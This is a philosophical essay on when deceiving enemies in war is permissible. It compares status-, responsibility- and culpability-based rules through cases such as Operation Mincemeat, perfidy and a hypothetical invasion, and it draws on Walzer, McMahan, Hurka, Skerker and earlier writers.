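# Who may be deceived in war: enemy status, responsibility and culpability as grounds of permission, and their application to AI

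## Deception, rights and liability in war

Military deception means misleading an enemy about one's forces, plans or position so that the enemy acts to its own disadvantage. Commanders have tried to surprise their enemies since at least the Trojan War, and US Army doctrine in the 1990s called deception the most important tool for achieving surprise. Mattox (1998) points out in *The Ethics of Military Deception* that people admire deception by a general as cunning and skill, though they would blame a deceiver in almost any other part of life.

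Most people would say that a soldier who falls for a decoy has no grounds for complaint, but the reason is less clear. He may have given up any complaint by belonging to the opposing force. Or he may have lost it because he is responsible for an unjust threat to the people who deceived him, or only if he is to blame for that threat. Philosophers developed these answers to explain when killing is permissible, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same soldier.

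### Deception, ruses and perfidy

To deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false, according to the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). Deception on this definition has to succeed, so a false radio message that nobody believes is only an attempt. A lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to someone so that they will take it as true. But a person can deceive without lying, or even using words, by packing a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief, or by wearing a police uniform without being a police officer. A true statement can also deceive if the speaker chooses it to suggest something false.

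The law of war permits some deceptions of an enemy and forbids others. The main text is Article 37 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

A ruse is an act that is meant to mislead an adversary or tempt him into recklessness, and that neither breaks the law of armed conflict nor exploits his trust in that law's protections. *The Ethics of Military Influence Operations* (Skerker 2023) uses Operation Mincemeat (1943) as a model case. British intelligence dressed a corpse as a Royal Marine, put faked letters about an invasion of Greece in its pocket and let it wash up in Spain. After the letters reached them, the Germans concentrated their defences on Greece while the Allies prepared to land in Sicily.

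Perfidy invites an adversary to rely on a protection that the law guarantees, with the intention of betraying that reliance. A soldier commits it if he pretends to be wounded and then kills the person who comes to help, to take the example in the Ukrainian Red Cross's *What Is Perfidy and Why Is It Prohibited under International Humanitarian Law?*

Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. The exact scope of this ban is in some dispute. The US Department of Defense's manual, quoted in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, suggests that such deception may be lawful when used only to take prisoners.

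### Why deceiving people ordinarily wrongs them

Some moralists would forbid much of this deception outright. Kant held that a lie harms humanity in general even when it harms no one in particular. Augustine sorted lies into eight kinds and condemned them all, including the lie that protects an innocent person from injury. Mattox treats their views as a serious challenge to military deception. But both were writing about lies, so the challenge does not extend to deception that makes no statement, such as the use of a decoy tank. *Lying, Deception and Kant* points out that even someone who thinks lying is always wrong will allow an innocent victim to hang her hat some way off to draw her enemy's fire. The same paper holds that deception without lying is still wrong when there is no reason in its favour.

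What could justify deception depends on why deception is wrong. Korsgaard's *What's Wrong With Lying?* sets out three answers for lies. Intuitionists think lying is wrong simply because it is lying, though a weightier duty can override the wrong. Consequentialists think it is wrong because it tends to do more harm than good. Kantians think it violates the hearer's autonomy, meaning their right to decide for themselves. Korsgaard adds that if lying is wrong for some reason, it is wrong only where that reason holds and nothing overrides it.

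Her own sympathies are Kantian. In a passage quoted in Mahon's *Why deception is worse than coercion* (2024), she says that deciding for oneself requires power over one's own actions, which force takes away, and knowledge of what is going on, which lies take away. Skerker points out that a robbery victim knows he is being robbed, whereas a deceived person thinks he is still acting on good information and in his own interest, even as he uses his own faculties to serve the deceiver's ends.

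Mincemeat fits this description exactly. German planners weighed the evidence, drew a reasonable conclusion and sent their own troops where the British wanted them. The Kantian account makes no exception for enemies, so if it is right about why deception wrongs people, the permission to deceive enemies has to come from somewhere else, most likely from their having lost a right that other people keep. A consequentialist could approve of Mincemeat without appealing to rights, on the ground that it saved more lives than it took. But the same reasoning would justify fooling a neutral fisherman whenever that saved as many lives on balance, and it doesn't explain why most people think the ruse did the German planners no wrong at all.

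### Losing the right to honest dealing

The case of the woman with the hat helps explain how someone loses such a right. Suppose a man with a rifle is hunting her through a wood because he is jealous of her success. She hangs her hat on a branch, he fires at it, and she gets away.

The gunman is *liable* to this deception, which means that he has lost a right and the trick does not wrong him. Ordinarily he has lost it by *forfeiture*, through his own actions. Skerker argues that people forfeit the right to honest dealing by violating the rights of others or plotting to, and that others may then deceive them if that is necessary to stop it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) lists some marks of liability to defensive killing: the attacker cannot complain of the harm, has no claim to compensation, and may not fight back. Some philosophers prefer to say that he never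 had a right against being stopped, but the difference matters little here. Liability is always to something in particular, so the gunman is liable to the hat trick but not to a lie that she tells his wife ten years later out of spite.

*Waiver*, by contrast, involves no wrongdoing. If the man and the woman are playing paintball, her hat trick wrongs him no more than before, because he agreed to a game in which players try to fool each other. Skerker gives the example of poker, and he thinks war and espionage work similarly. In his view, the German intelligence officers who believed the Mincemeat letters had waived their claim to honesty by practising deception themselves. That is plausible for professional spies but much less so for conscripts. Lazar, in *Just War Theory*, allows soldiers only a very limited waiver even for killing. Roughly, they ask the enemy to stop fighting or, failing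 that, to fight them and leave civilians alone.

The gunman might instead have an *excuse* for shooting her. Perhaps kidnappers will kill his children unless he does, or perhaps she is the identical twin of an escaped murderer and he has every reason to think that she has come to kill him. She is still innocent and shooting her would still be wrong, but the duress or the blameless mistake reduces or removes his blame. A justification, by contrast, would make the act permissible. Whether a gunman with a good excuse still forfeits his rights is probably the most contested question in the debate.

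Finally, suppose that she reaches a farmhouse and gets the keys to the farmer's truck by telling him that his barn is on fire. The farmer has not forfeited any rights or agreed to be deceived. If her lie is permissible, it is because of a *lesser-evil justification*, which allows wronging someone who is not liable only when doing so prevents a much greater harm. The person wronged keeps a claim to compensation, which for a lie might start with an apology. Korsgaard notes that people who tell justified lies often feel guilty towards the person they lied to and want to apologise once the need has passed. The farmer, unlike the jealous gunman, seems the right person to receive that apology.

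Liability alone does not make a defensive act permissible. The act must also be *necessary*, meaning that no less harmful means would work. Only means available to the defender on her evidence count, so a hidden trapdoor she doesn't know about makes no difference. Necessity also depends on the chances of success. If killing an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of saving the victim and breaking the attacker's arm has a 10 per cent chance, killing still seems necessary, but it may not be if breaking the arm has a 70 per cent chance. The act must also be *proportionate*, meaning that the harm it causes must not be excessive relative to the harm it prevents. Someone who can stop a slap only with a flamethrower must accept the slap. On Lazar's helpful account, necessity compares the ways of averting a threat with one another, and proportionality compares the best of them with letting the threat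 come about.

Deception often seems to satisfy both tests. If the hat will probably work, the woman should not shoot. But the harm of a deception includes any harm the deceived person then does. Skerker describes ruses in which false signals lead an army to fire on and kill its own soldiers. Proportionality also sets a much stricter limit on harm to people who are not liable, and false stories easily reach them. A rumour that army hospitals use tainted blood might demoralise the enemy's soldiers but also destroy the public's trust in its doctors. Mahon denies that the woman may deceive wherever she may shoot. He thinks deceiving is worse than shooting when the harm is equal, so the permission to deceive needs its own argument.

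### Four facts about an enemy

People often run together four things that can be true of someone on the other side.

*Belonging to a force* means being a member of it. Under the Protocol, members of a party's armed forces are combatants, except for medical personnel and chaplains. Combatants have the right to take a direct part in the fighting, and the enemy may lawfully attack them. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting.

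A person *plays a part in an attack* if their actions causally contribute to carrying it out, whatever they know or intend. Lazar observes that many soldiers contribute little or nothing, whether through fear, disgust, principle or ineptitude. An outsider, however, may play a decisive part. In a thought experiment from *Self-Defense*, a stranger does not know that a terrorist has rigged his phone, and his next call will set off a bomb that kills someone.

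*Being responsible for an unjust threat* requires more than causing it. A threat is unjust if the person in danger is not liable to it. On the philosopher Michael Otsuka's test, someone is responsible for a threat if they are of sound mind, in control of their actions and aware of the danger those actions pose. The gunman who mistakes the woman for her murderous twin meets all three conditions.

*Being to blame* for the threat takes more again, because a full excuse removes it. That same gunman is responsible and blameless.

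Three rules about deception follow, depending on which fact about people makes it permissible to deceive them. A status rule permits deceiving people because they belong to the enemy force. It fits the moral equality of combatants, the view that soldiers on both sides have the same rights in battle whatever their cause. A responsibility rule permits deceiving people because they are morally responsible for an unjust threat, even if they have an excuse. Jeff McMahan, the best-known critic of moral equality, bases liability to be killed on the same kind of responsibility. A culpability rule permits deceiving people only if they are to blame for such a threat. The responsibility and culpability rules both need a distinction that the law of combat does not use, between just combatants, who fight for a side whose war is justified, and unjust combatants, who fight for a side whose war is not.

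### Six people in one war

Suppose that a large state invades a smaller neighbour, unprovoked, to seize its mines. One night, while an invading armoured column waits to cross a river, the defenders use the column's own radio frequency to send a false report that the northern bridge is mined. The invaders have also set up a row of inflatable tanks facing the defenders' trenches, and by the end of the night the two tricks have deceived six people.

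| Person | Membership | Part in the attack | Knowledge and freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer | Invading army | Commands the column | Knows the war is unjust and could resign |
| The deceived conscript | Invading army | Drives a tank | Sincerely believes the state's story that the neighbour is massacring a minority, and has no other source of news |
| The coerced conscript | Invading army | Loads a gun | Thinks the war is wrong, but the army shoots those who refuse to serve |
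| The saboteur | Invading army | Has the job of fuelling the column, and secretly ruins the fuel | Joined up in order to stop the invasion |
| The defender | Defending army | Aims a missile at the column | Fights to protect the towns behind the river |
| The propagandist | None; a civilian | Fires nothing, but wrote the massacre story that fills the ranks | Knows the story is false and enjoys the work |

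The false report about the bridge fools the four people in the column and the propagandist, who gets it from the army's press office and puts it on the morning news. The inflatable tanks fool the defender.

A test of membership in the enemy forces covers both the officer and the saboteur, although only the officer is trying to get the tanks across the river. It excludes the propagandist, who may well be more to blame than either conscript. The defender and the column are equally dangerous to each other. The defender cannot tell the officer, the two conscripts and the saboteur apart from across the river, because they all wear the same uniform.

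## Enemy status as the ground of permission

The easiest rule for the defender would be that anyone in the invaders' uniform may be deceived by a false radio message, just as they may be attacked with a missile. The best-known argument for a rule like this concerns killing. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) tried to explain why soldiers on both sides may kill one another but may not kill prisoners or civilians. His view fits the modern law of war, and Lazar (2017), in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*, points out that the book appeared in the same year as the first Additional Protocol. It fits older thinking much less well. Steinhoff (2012) notes in *Rights, Liability, and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that the dominant view from Augustine onwards was that soldiers in a justified war may kill their enemies, but their enemies, with some qualifications, may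 not kill them.

### How soldiers lose their immunity

Walzer begins with the claim that everyone has a right not to be attacked. Nobody has to earn this right, so he needs to explain how anyone loses it. He thinks people lose it only through some act of their own. Soldiers lose it by becoming fighters, who train, carry weapons and fight on command. A soldier may have had very few options, but he has still, in Walzer's words, "allowed himself to be made into a dangerous man".

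An enemy soldier may be attacked even when he poses no danger at the time. Walzer retells several stories about soldiers who had an easy shot at an enemy and did not want to take it. Robert Graves had a German who was taking a bath in his telescopic sight, and he passed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the man. George Orwell held his fire when he saw a man run along a parapet holding up his trousers. On Walzer's view Orwell was kind, but Graves's sergeant violated nobody's rights, because fighting is the business of soldiers as a class and the bather was still a member of that class.

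Walzer also holds that soldiers are responsible for how they fight but not for the war itself, which is "the king's business". His evidence is that people praise Erwin Rommel, one of Hitler's generals, for burning an order to kill all enemy soldiers found behind the German line. Walzer argues that this praise would sound very odd if Rommel were also responsible for Hitler's war, because he would then be like a man who breaks into a house and kills some of the family but spares the grandmother.

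If all this is right, soldiers on both sides may kill each other, because they have all lost their immunity in the same way and none of them answers for the cause. Barry and Christie's *The Moral Equality of Combatants* calls this permission a *privilege* rather than a *claim-right*. Someone with a privilege does no wrong by acting on it. A claim-right also puts other people under a duty, in this case not to get in the way. Two shoppers who reach for the last loaf both have a privilege to take it, and neither has to stand aside for the other.

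The same would apply to ruses. If the defenders have a privilege to send the false report about the bridge, they do no wrong by sending it, and the officer in the column does no wrong by doubting it, sending out a scout or jamming the frequency. If they had a claim-right, he would be obliged not to interfere with the trick, which is absurd.

Walzer seems to give two different reasons why soldiers lose their rights. On Lazar's reading, a person can make himself a target by threatening me, or surrender his rights by taking part in an army and letting it make him dangerous. Koontz similarly finds that Walzer lets people lose immunity either by posing a direct threat or by consenting, and that he applies the two tests inconsistently. The tests can give different results. The saboteur joined the army but threatens nobody across the river, since the fuel he has ruined will stop the tanks. The coerced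 conscript loads a gun that may well kill the defender, but it is hard to describe him as having consented.

The claim that soldiers bear no responsibility for the wars they serve in is shakier. When the Allies captured General von Arnim in North Africa, Eisenhower's staff suggested that he receive the general, as was traditional. Eisenhower refused because he saw the war as a fight against an evil conspiracy and would not treat von Arnim as a fellow professional. Walzer sympathises with the refusal. Barry and Christie reply that Walzer cannot easily share Eisenhower's attitude while holding that soldiers are not responsible for their wars. They add that, on Walzer's view, nobody could have a duty to desert an army merely because its war is unjust. McMahan objects more fundamentally that people who defend the innocent against aggression have done nothing to lose their rights.

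### From killing to deceiving

If Walzer is right that soldiers lose their right to life, it may seem that they also lose any right to the truth, since almost anyone would rather be deceived by an inflatable tank than attacked by a real one.

Mattox comes close to arguing this outright. He says it should surprise no one that war, which allows armies to kill, to lock people up without due process and to destroy property, also allows deception. But he adds that states must generally recognise the practice as something that happens in war, and that it must stay within definite limits.

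Walzer compares a ban on ambushes and surprise attacks to a rule, described by anthropologists, that warriors must shoot arrows without feathers. Such rules are good because they save lives, and someone who breaks one deserves criticism. But both sides could agree to drop the rule without violating any basic principle, because the man hit by a feathered arrow was liable to be attacked anyway. Walzer also treats camouflage and concealment as legitimate. He does not state a general permission to deceive enemy soldiers; that is an inference from these remarks.

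The inference also assumes that if you may kill someone, you may do anything less bad to him. That assumption is false. An army may blow up a tank gunner, but it may not torture him, even if he would choose an hour of torture over death. Mattox counts the ban on torture among the limits on what even a just side may do.

Walzer holds that prisoners and the wounded are no longer open to attack, so permission to deceive them cannot rest on permission to kill them. An interrogator who wants to tell a prisoner, falsely, that his friends have already talked needs a separate justification. Skerker thinks that lies in interrogation can sometimes be justified, if they are necessary and proportionate.

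Feigned surrender is the clearest counterexample. The defenders may kill the crew of an advancing tank with a missile or mislead them with a decoy, but they may not wave a white flag, wait for the crew to climb out and then shoot them. The false surrender would kill the same people as the missile and, like the decoy, would deceive them. So permission to kill and permission to deceive do not together amount to permission to kill by any deception that works.

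Mattox finds an explanation in the jurist Emer de Vattel. In 1758, while France and England were at war, Vattel repeated a report that an English frigate had made distress signals off the French coast and captured the sailors who came out to help. He thought the trick deserved severe punishment. A crew that signals distress implicitly promises safety to anyone who answers, so the frigate's crew had broken faith with their rescuers and had also discouraged others from going out to help in the future.

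Walzer describes a harder case, in which French resistance fighters during the German occupation dressed as peasants and dug potatoes beside a road. When a German platoon marched past, they picked up hidden guns and hit fourteen men. Walzer says this was more like assassination than war because of the kind and degree of deceit involved, not simply the surprise. Since the Germans were soldiers, they would have had no complaint about an ordinary ambush. His explanation is mainly about protecting civilians, who can be safe from soldiers only if soldiers feel safe among them. That could make the attack wrong even if the fourteen Germans had no personal claim not to be deceived in this way.

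It seems better to ask why the soldier lost his immunity than to assume that permission to kill him includes permission for every lesser act. If he lost it because he is dangerous, misleading him about where his enemies are is one way of dealing with the danger. This reasoning supports decoys and false radio messages. It gives much less support to a forged letter telling a gunner that his daughter has died, even though the letter might keep him from fighting for a week, and no support to cheating him out of his savings.

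Hugo Grotius, a Dutch jurist, had defended deception in war without basing it on the permission to kill. In *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625) he argues that a false statement is a wrongful lie only if the hearer still has a right to judge freely and the statement violates it. The hearer can give up this right, and a stronger right on the speaker's side can also defeat it. Grotius allows false statements to an enemy but not false promises, so he would allow the report about the bridge but not a fake offer of a truce. In a passage that Mattox quotes, he warns that rulers who abandon good faith will be like wild beasts. His account leaves open which fact about an enemy ends the right. If a stronger right defeats it, perhaps only the side with a just cause can claim the permission, but if enemies have given it up, both sides may have done so.

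### Consent, volunteers and the boxing ring

In *Liability and just cause*, Hurka (2007) thinks McMahan's criticism of the usual argument for equality is decisive, and defends equality by appeal to consent instead. He argues that volunteers on both sides freely give up their right not to be killed by enemy soldiers. This permission covers only enemies who have given up the same right, and only during formal hostilities. Hurka compares the volunteers to boxers, who let each other do in the ring what would be assault outside it. A boxer agrees to one bout at a time, whereas a soldier gives permission to every enemy in every future war, but both permissions are voluntary and do not depend on who ought to win.

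One objection is that nobody can sign away his right to life. Hurka imagines that A pays B $100,000 a year for ten years in return for an enforceable right to kill him at the end. Many people would say that A still may not kill B. Hurka replies that the soldier's bargain is different, because the soldier gives the enemy only a liberty to attack him, keeps his own right to fight back, and gets the same liberty in return. He can also withdraw his permission at any time by deserting or surrendering. Either may well put him in prison, but he would be risking less than death.

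This worry hardly arises with deception, because people readily give up their claim to the truth for a card game or a magic show, and few would call that claim inalienable. An argument from enlistment might therefore justify using a decoy even if it is too weak to justify killing.

Deception might also avoid a limit that Hurka accepts on fighting. Most armies kill some civilians without aiming at them, and that harm has to be proportionate. A side without a just cause has no relevant good to set against the harm, so its soldiers can hardly ever fight permissibly, except perhaps in a war fought entirely at sea. Decoys such as inflatable tanks kill no civilians, so on this reasoning the invaders' use of them could be permissible even though their shelling is not. But the decoys are difficult to judge on their own, because their purpose is to help the same army win.

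Conscripts are a more serious problem for Hurka's argument, which he says works most clearly when both armies are made up of volunteers. The column includes two conscripts, and the coerced one cannot withdraw on the terms Hurka describes because his army shoots people who refuse to serve. He could be killed whether he serves or refuses.

In Yitzhak Benbaji's version, as Barry and Christie report it, people can waive rights by tacitly accepting a practice whose rules they consider fair and good for everyone involved. A boxer does this just by getting into the ring, and soldiers do something similar when they fight under the rules of war, even if they did not enlist freely. One could easily extend this to ruses, since an army that camouflages its own guns seems to have accepted that the enemy will do the same.

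Barry and Christie doubt that this sort of acceptance is worth much. A soldier who rejected the rules would still be at war, but without any rules. Real boxers also do much more than step into a ring. They sign waivers and contracts, and they touch gloves even before sparring. Barry and Christie compare a war of defence to a man having a picnic in the ring with his family when a boxer attacks him. The man does not agree to a bout by hitting back.

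The defender by the river is in much the same position as the man with the picnic. He may have volunteered, but he did it to protect the towns behind him. He or his side also uses tricks, but that does not look like consent to being tricked. The hunted woman who hung her hat on a branch did not, by doing so, agree to let the gunman fool her in return.

Mattox appeals to shared expectations where the others appeal to consent. In American football each team expects the other to disguise its plays, and a team that falls for a good fake may even admire it. It would feel only scorn if the other side scored by throwing the ball out through the spectators and back in near the goal. This explains well why soldiers accept decoys and resent false white flags. It explains less well why the deceived person would have no complaint, because people can expect a wrong and still suffer it. A tourist who was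 warned about pickpockets still has a grievance against the one who takes his wallet. Mattox admits that a society can adopt a repugnant practice, such as genocide in Nazi Germany, and he falls back on a general duty of good faith, which ruses are supposed to respect. Even then the two sides may not expect the same things, and Mattox compares some wars to a match in which one team plays soccer and the other plays rugby.

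### Skerker's test and Operation Mincemeat

The waiver that Skerker illustrates with poker also depends on the practice that people have joined, and he requires that practice to be a permissible one. He then offers four questions for judging a planned message, which he wants to keep simple enough for junior personnel to use:

1. Is the message deceptive, or likely to stir up antisocial emotions such as hatred?
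2. Is the audience liable to deception or manipulation?
3. Is the purpose just?
4. Are the side effects proportionate to the purpose?

If the answer to the first question is yes, a senior officer should look at the plan. A deceptive message must then pass the other three, and it is presumptively immoral if it fails any of them.

Operation Mincemeat meets Skerker's conditions for permissible deception. He considers its audience liable because the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, trained its officers both to deceive and to watch for deception. He also considers the purpose just. He expects little collateral harm because the Germans had every reason to keep the planted letters secret, and the worst he foresees from a leak is that some Greeks might have fled for fear of an invasion that was not planned.

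But the trick also affected people outside the Abwehr. According to Mattox, Hitler saw and initialled the intelligence report on the documents and immediately changed his orders. The German soldiers who then prepared to defend the wrong coast had not read the letters, and most of them had probably never deceived an enemy. If people waive their claim to honest dealing by practising deception, the waiver covers the Abwehr and perhaps Hitler, but not obviously an infantryman. Elsewhere, when Skerker approves of false signals that trick an army into firing on its own troops, he relies on the simpler status rule, saying only that military actors are liable to deception.

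With his third question, he again departs from this view. He gives governments a lot of room to decide what national security requires and lets their soldiers rely on lawful orders, but he excludes patently unjust projects, including the theft of natural resources. The invaders want their neighbour's mines, so their inflatable tanks should fail his test. But the defender is still a soldier, and if soldiers are liable to deception, the invaders would act wrongly in fooling him without wronging him in particular. This is consistent, since the wrong could be to the people in the towns, though the defender might reasonably feel that he had been wronged too.

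### Membership and the saboteur

Perhaps belonging to the army is enough to make a soldier liable, without any appeal to danger or consent. Walzer moved towards this view in later work. On Lazar's summary, soldiers are liable because they are members of a collective engaged in hostilities, whatever they do as individuals. Christopher Kutz defends a related view. As Barry and Christie describe it, a soldier acts as a member of one group towards another, and the group's shared political project can give him permissions he would not have alone. Barry and Christie ask how a group could acquire the power to authorise some of its members to harm outsiders. It is just as hard to see how it could authorise them to lie to outsiders, since a state cannot make it permissible to swindle foreigners by employing the swindlers.

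A test of membership also includes people it should not. Werner Heisenberg was one of the leading scientists in Germany's wartime nuclear project, and some observers believe that he and his team deliberately slowed the work to keep the bomb from Hitler. This is disputed, but Barry and Christie ask what would follow if it were true. The scientists would still be legitimate targets under a membership test, because they filled roles designed to serve the war. If their motives and their effect on the project exempt them, it is unclear why everyone else in the army should not be assessed individually too. Barry and Christie direct this objection at Noam Zohar and Saba Bazargan, who use collective membership to explain why only soldiers on the unjust side are liable. The objection applies at least as strongly to a rule that treats both sides alike.

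The saboteur in the column is like Heisenberg on a smaller scale, and the false report could harm him. If he believes that the bridge is mined and the tanks will not advance, he may decide not to risk ruining the fuel that night. Walzer says that soldiers lose their rights by fighting "whatever their private hopes and intentions", which would mean that the defenders have not wronged him. The defenders had no way of knowing about him, which is a good reason not to blame them, but it does not show that he had lost his claim to the truth.

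The membership test also leaves people out. Barry and Christie quote Helen Frowe's remark that it would be very odd if people who pose an unjust threat got to decide among themselves who was liable. Under a pure membership rule, the invading state makes that decision by choosing whom to enrol. Because it has kept its propagandist a civilian, the rule forbids the defenders from targeting him with deception.

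Walzer holds that some civilians lose their protection from attack. Workers in a tank factory may be attacked while they are at work, because they make what soldiers need to fight. Workers who process army rations keep their protection, because soldiers would need to eat in peacetime too. A massacre story that draws recruits seems closer to a tank than to rations. But Walzer has weapons and military supplies in mind, and extending the category to stories would expose many newspaper columnists to attack.

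### The rule applied to the six

Membership alone permits deceiving five of the six people. Consent by enlistment is supposed to explain why membership matters, but it justifies deceiving fewer of them.

| Person | Membership alone | Consent by enlistment |
|---|---|---|
| The officer | Permitted | Permitted, since he could resign and stays |
| The deceived conscript | Permitted | Doubtful, since he did not volunteer |
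| The coerced conscript | Permitted | Not permitted, since he serves under threat of death |
| The saboteur | Permitted | Probably permitted, since he joined up by choice |
| The defender | Permitted | Doubtful, even if he volunteered, since he did so to stop an invasion |
| The propagandist | Not permitted | Not permitted, since he never joined |

The verdict on the propagandist still allows the defenders to issue their report. They meant it for the column and he happened to hear it, so a supporter of the status rule could treat his mistake as a side effect, as the law treats unintended harm to civilians near a military target. The rule lets the invaders trick the man who is protecting the towns, and lets the defenders trick the boy who believed the massacre story, but it forbids the defenders to aim a lie at the propagandist who wrote that story.

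## Responsibility for an unjust threat as the ground of permission

The status rule implies that the invaders do not wrong the defender when they fool him with inflatable tanks, but McMahan's theory of liability implies that they do.

### Why posing a threat is not enough

Suppose that a murderer with a knife is chasing someone, and a police officer threatens his life by aiming her gun at him. If people lost their rights simply by threatening others, he could shoot her first without wronging her, which hardly anyone believes. In a passage that Steinhoff quotes, Grotius similarly says that people who have given others just cause for war have no more right to fight back than a criminal has against the officers who come to arrest him.

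McMahan (2004), in *The Ethics of Killing in War*, uses one of Walzer's own examples against him, in which a robber shoots a bank guard who is reaching for his gun. Walzer calls this murder because the robber had no right to rob the bank. He also calls aggressive war a crime, so he has to explain how an invading soldier differs from the robber. He answers that soldiers have very little choice, because states conscript, pressure and lie to them. McMahan replies that these facts are at best excuses, not justifications. In *On the Moral Equality of Combatants*, he argues that if someone will kill you unless you fight a stranger to the death, you gain no more right to kill the stranger than you would by needing one of his organs.

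The threat test also gives odd results at the start of a war. Soldiers asleep in the barracks of a peaceful country threaten nobody. So on this test, as McMahan points out, an aggressor would wrong them by attacking without warning but might not wrong them by attacking once they had reached their guns. Similarly, if a state about to invade says that the tanks on the border are there for an exercise, the lie wrongs the soldiers who believe it, but a similar lie a week into the war would not.

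### Responsibility for the threat

McMahan's own account starts from a science fiction case. A villain drugs a woman and puts a device in her brain that makes her hunt you until you are dead. Part of her may watch in horror, but she cannot stop herself. After an accident, the villain is now bedridden, breathes through a respirator and cannot call her off. You can save yourself only by shooting the woman or by escaping in a car that needs the respirator's battery. Only the woman now threatens you, but if you must kill one of them, it seems you should kill the villain, because he is responsible for someone having to die.

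McMahan concludes that posing an unjust threat is neither necessary nor sufficient for liability. He admits that this goes against common sense, since most people think you may shoot the woman if you have no other way to save yourself. But the only difference he can find between her and a bystander is their place in the chain of causes. McMahan (2018) still holds that neither forfeits the right not to be killed.

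*The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (McMahan, 2005) gives the fuller definition. A person is liable if, by acting without objective justification, he is morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm to others. Objective justification depends on the facts, not on what the person reasonably believed. The defender's missile threatens people who are themselves liable, and he is justified in firing it, so he keeps his rights.

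### Why responsibility and not blame

McMahan calls his use of the word "responsibility" eccentric, because it does not imply any fault in the person. His best example is a careful driver whose well-kept car goes out of control through freak bad luck and heads for a pedestrian, who can save herself only by blowing up the car. The driver is not to blame, but he chose to drive for his own purposes, knowing that this carried a tiny risk to others. One of the two has to suffer the whole harm, and McMahan thinks it is fair that the driver should. He concedes that the difference between them is slight. If the pedestrian could save both their lives by accepting a minor injury, she might have to.

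In the 1990s McMahan thought that liability required blame. Lazar (2010), in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, traces McMahan's later change of view to a practical worry. Many soldiers in unjust wars have good excuses, and if excused soldiers kept all their rights, the side with the just cause could hardly fight without killing people who were not liable.

McMahan marks the limit of his newer view with the case of a stranger whose phone has been rigged to set off a bomb. The stranger is a sane adult who acts freely and is about to kill someone. McMahan once assumed that this made a person responsible, at least to some degree. He later rejected that assumption because the stranger cannot foresee the danger. People know that driving puts others at risk, but nobody thinks that making a phone call does. The person tied to the bomb might still be justified in killing the stranger,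 but not on the ground that the stranger had made himself liable.

Soldiers seem much more like the driver than the man with the phone, since they know that their weapons kill people. In 2004 McMahan wrote that ignorance and duress never remove all of a soldier's responsibility. His essay *Child Soldiers*, however, allows that a soldier may not be responsible at all if all the evidence he can get supports his side's cause. The deceived conscript, who has no source of news except the state, nearly fits this description. The 2005 test still seems to count against him, because driving a tank into another country obviously puts the people who live there at risk.

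Responsibility comes in degrees, and on this theory liability does too. McMahan applies this to the first US war against Iraq. He thinks the coalition was permitted to harm Iraq's Republican Guard, who were well-paid volunteers loyal to the regime, as much as it needed to. But it may have had to accept extra risks to spare the conscripts, whom the regime had forced into the desert by threatening them and their families.

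### From killing to deceiving

McMahan writes about killing, though he says much of his account extends to other ways of harming people. If it extends to deception, the invaders are permitted hardly any tricks. Their inflatable tanks are a lawful ruse, but they wrong the defender, who has kept his claim not to have his judgement turned against the people he is protecting. The invaders might answer that the decoys save their soldiers' lives. McMahan holds that soldiers in an unjust war generally cannot plead self-defence, because they could save themselves by surrendering. This is less convincing for the coerced conscript, whose army might shoot him for trying to surrender.

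The one exception for the invaders is that if the defenders were about to shell a hospital, the invaders could attack them to prevent it, and presumably could also mislead the gunners about where the hospital was.

The defenders, on the other hand, may deceive almost everyone in the column. The degree of responsibility required is low enough to include most child soldiers. *Child Soldiers* describes an eight-year-old boy whom armed men force to kill his best friend in front of their village. They take him away, train him for several years, then give him drugs and a gun and send him to fight at eleven or twelve. McMahan thinks there is a real case that this boy is not responsible for anything he does in battle. But the law counts every soldier under 18 as a child soldier, and a 17-year-old is not very different from a 19-year-old. He concludes that child soldiers in general are liable to a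 much reduced degree, and that their opponents should take greater risks to harm them less.

Deception may be a good way to harm child soldiers less. A false radio message that sends a unit of them down an empty road does them far less damage than a mortar. The deception might be permissible even if none of the children were responsible for the threat they posed, because McMahan allows people to do to a non-responsible attacker whatever they could permissibly do to a bystander to save their own lives. The justification would then be that deceiving the children is the lesser evil.

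Some deceptions may require more than responsibility. McMahan (2011), in *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War*, distinguishes harm that removes a threat from harm that makes use of its victim, such as killing civilians to frighten others into giving up. He suggests that a person may have to be significantly to blame to be liable to be killed in the second way. The false report about the bridge only removes a threat, since the defenders would be just as well off if the column had never come. If they instead fake an order that gets a gunner to fire on his own comrades, they use him as a weapon and gain something they could not have had without him. If McMahan's suggestion holds for deception too, the coerced conscript could be liable to the false report but not to the false order.

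The responsibility rule and the status rule therefore disagree sharply about whether the invaders may deceive the defenders, but they largely agree about which invaders the defenders may deceive. Within the column, they clearly disagree only about the saboteur.

The disagreement is much greater over civilians. In 1954 executives of the United Fruit Company persuaded the US government to organise a coup in Guatemala, and the new regime returned land to the company that the old one had nationalised. McMahan thinks the executives were at least as responsible as the soldiers who carried out the coup, and were legitimate targets. The propagandist by the river is in much the same position. So it is broadly true only of soldiers that the responsibility rule changes who may deceive more than it changes whom the just side may deceive.

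### Augustine and Aquinas on ambushes

The link between a just cause and permission to deceive is much older than McMahan's work. In the Book of Joshua, God tells Joshua to lay an ambush for the city of Ai. Joshua hides some of his men behind the city while the rest pretend to run away, and the defenders chase them and leave the gates open. Augustine, discussing the story in his *Questions on the Heptateuch*, says that in a just war it makes no difference to justice whether one wins in open battle or by ambush. Thomas Aquinas quotes this in the *Summa Theologiae*, where he concludes that ambushes are lawful in a just war.

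But Aquinas's permission is narrow. He says it is always wrong to deceive an enemy by telling him something false or by breaking a promise. A commander may hide his plans, which Aquinas does not consider deception, properly speaking. He would therefore let the defenders conceal a gun in a wood but would forbid the false report about the bridge. It is harder to say how he would judge a decoy, or Joshua's pretended retreat, which did more than hide a plan. His view is good evidence that a just cause was supposed to matter, but it gives little support to the claim that anyone who may be attacked may also be lied to.

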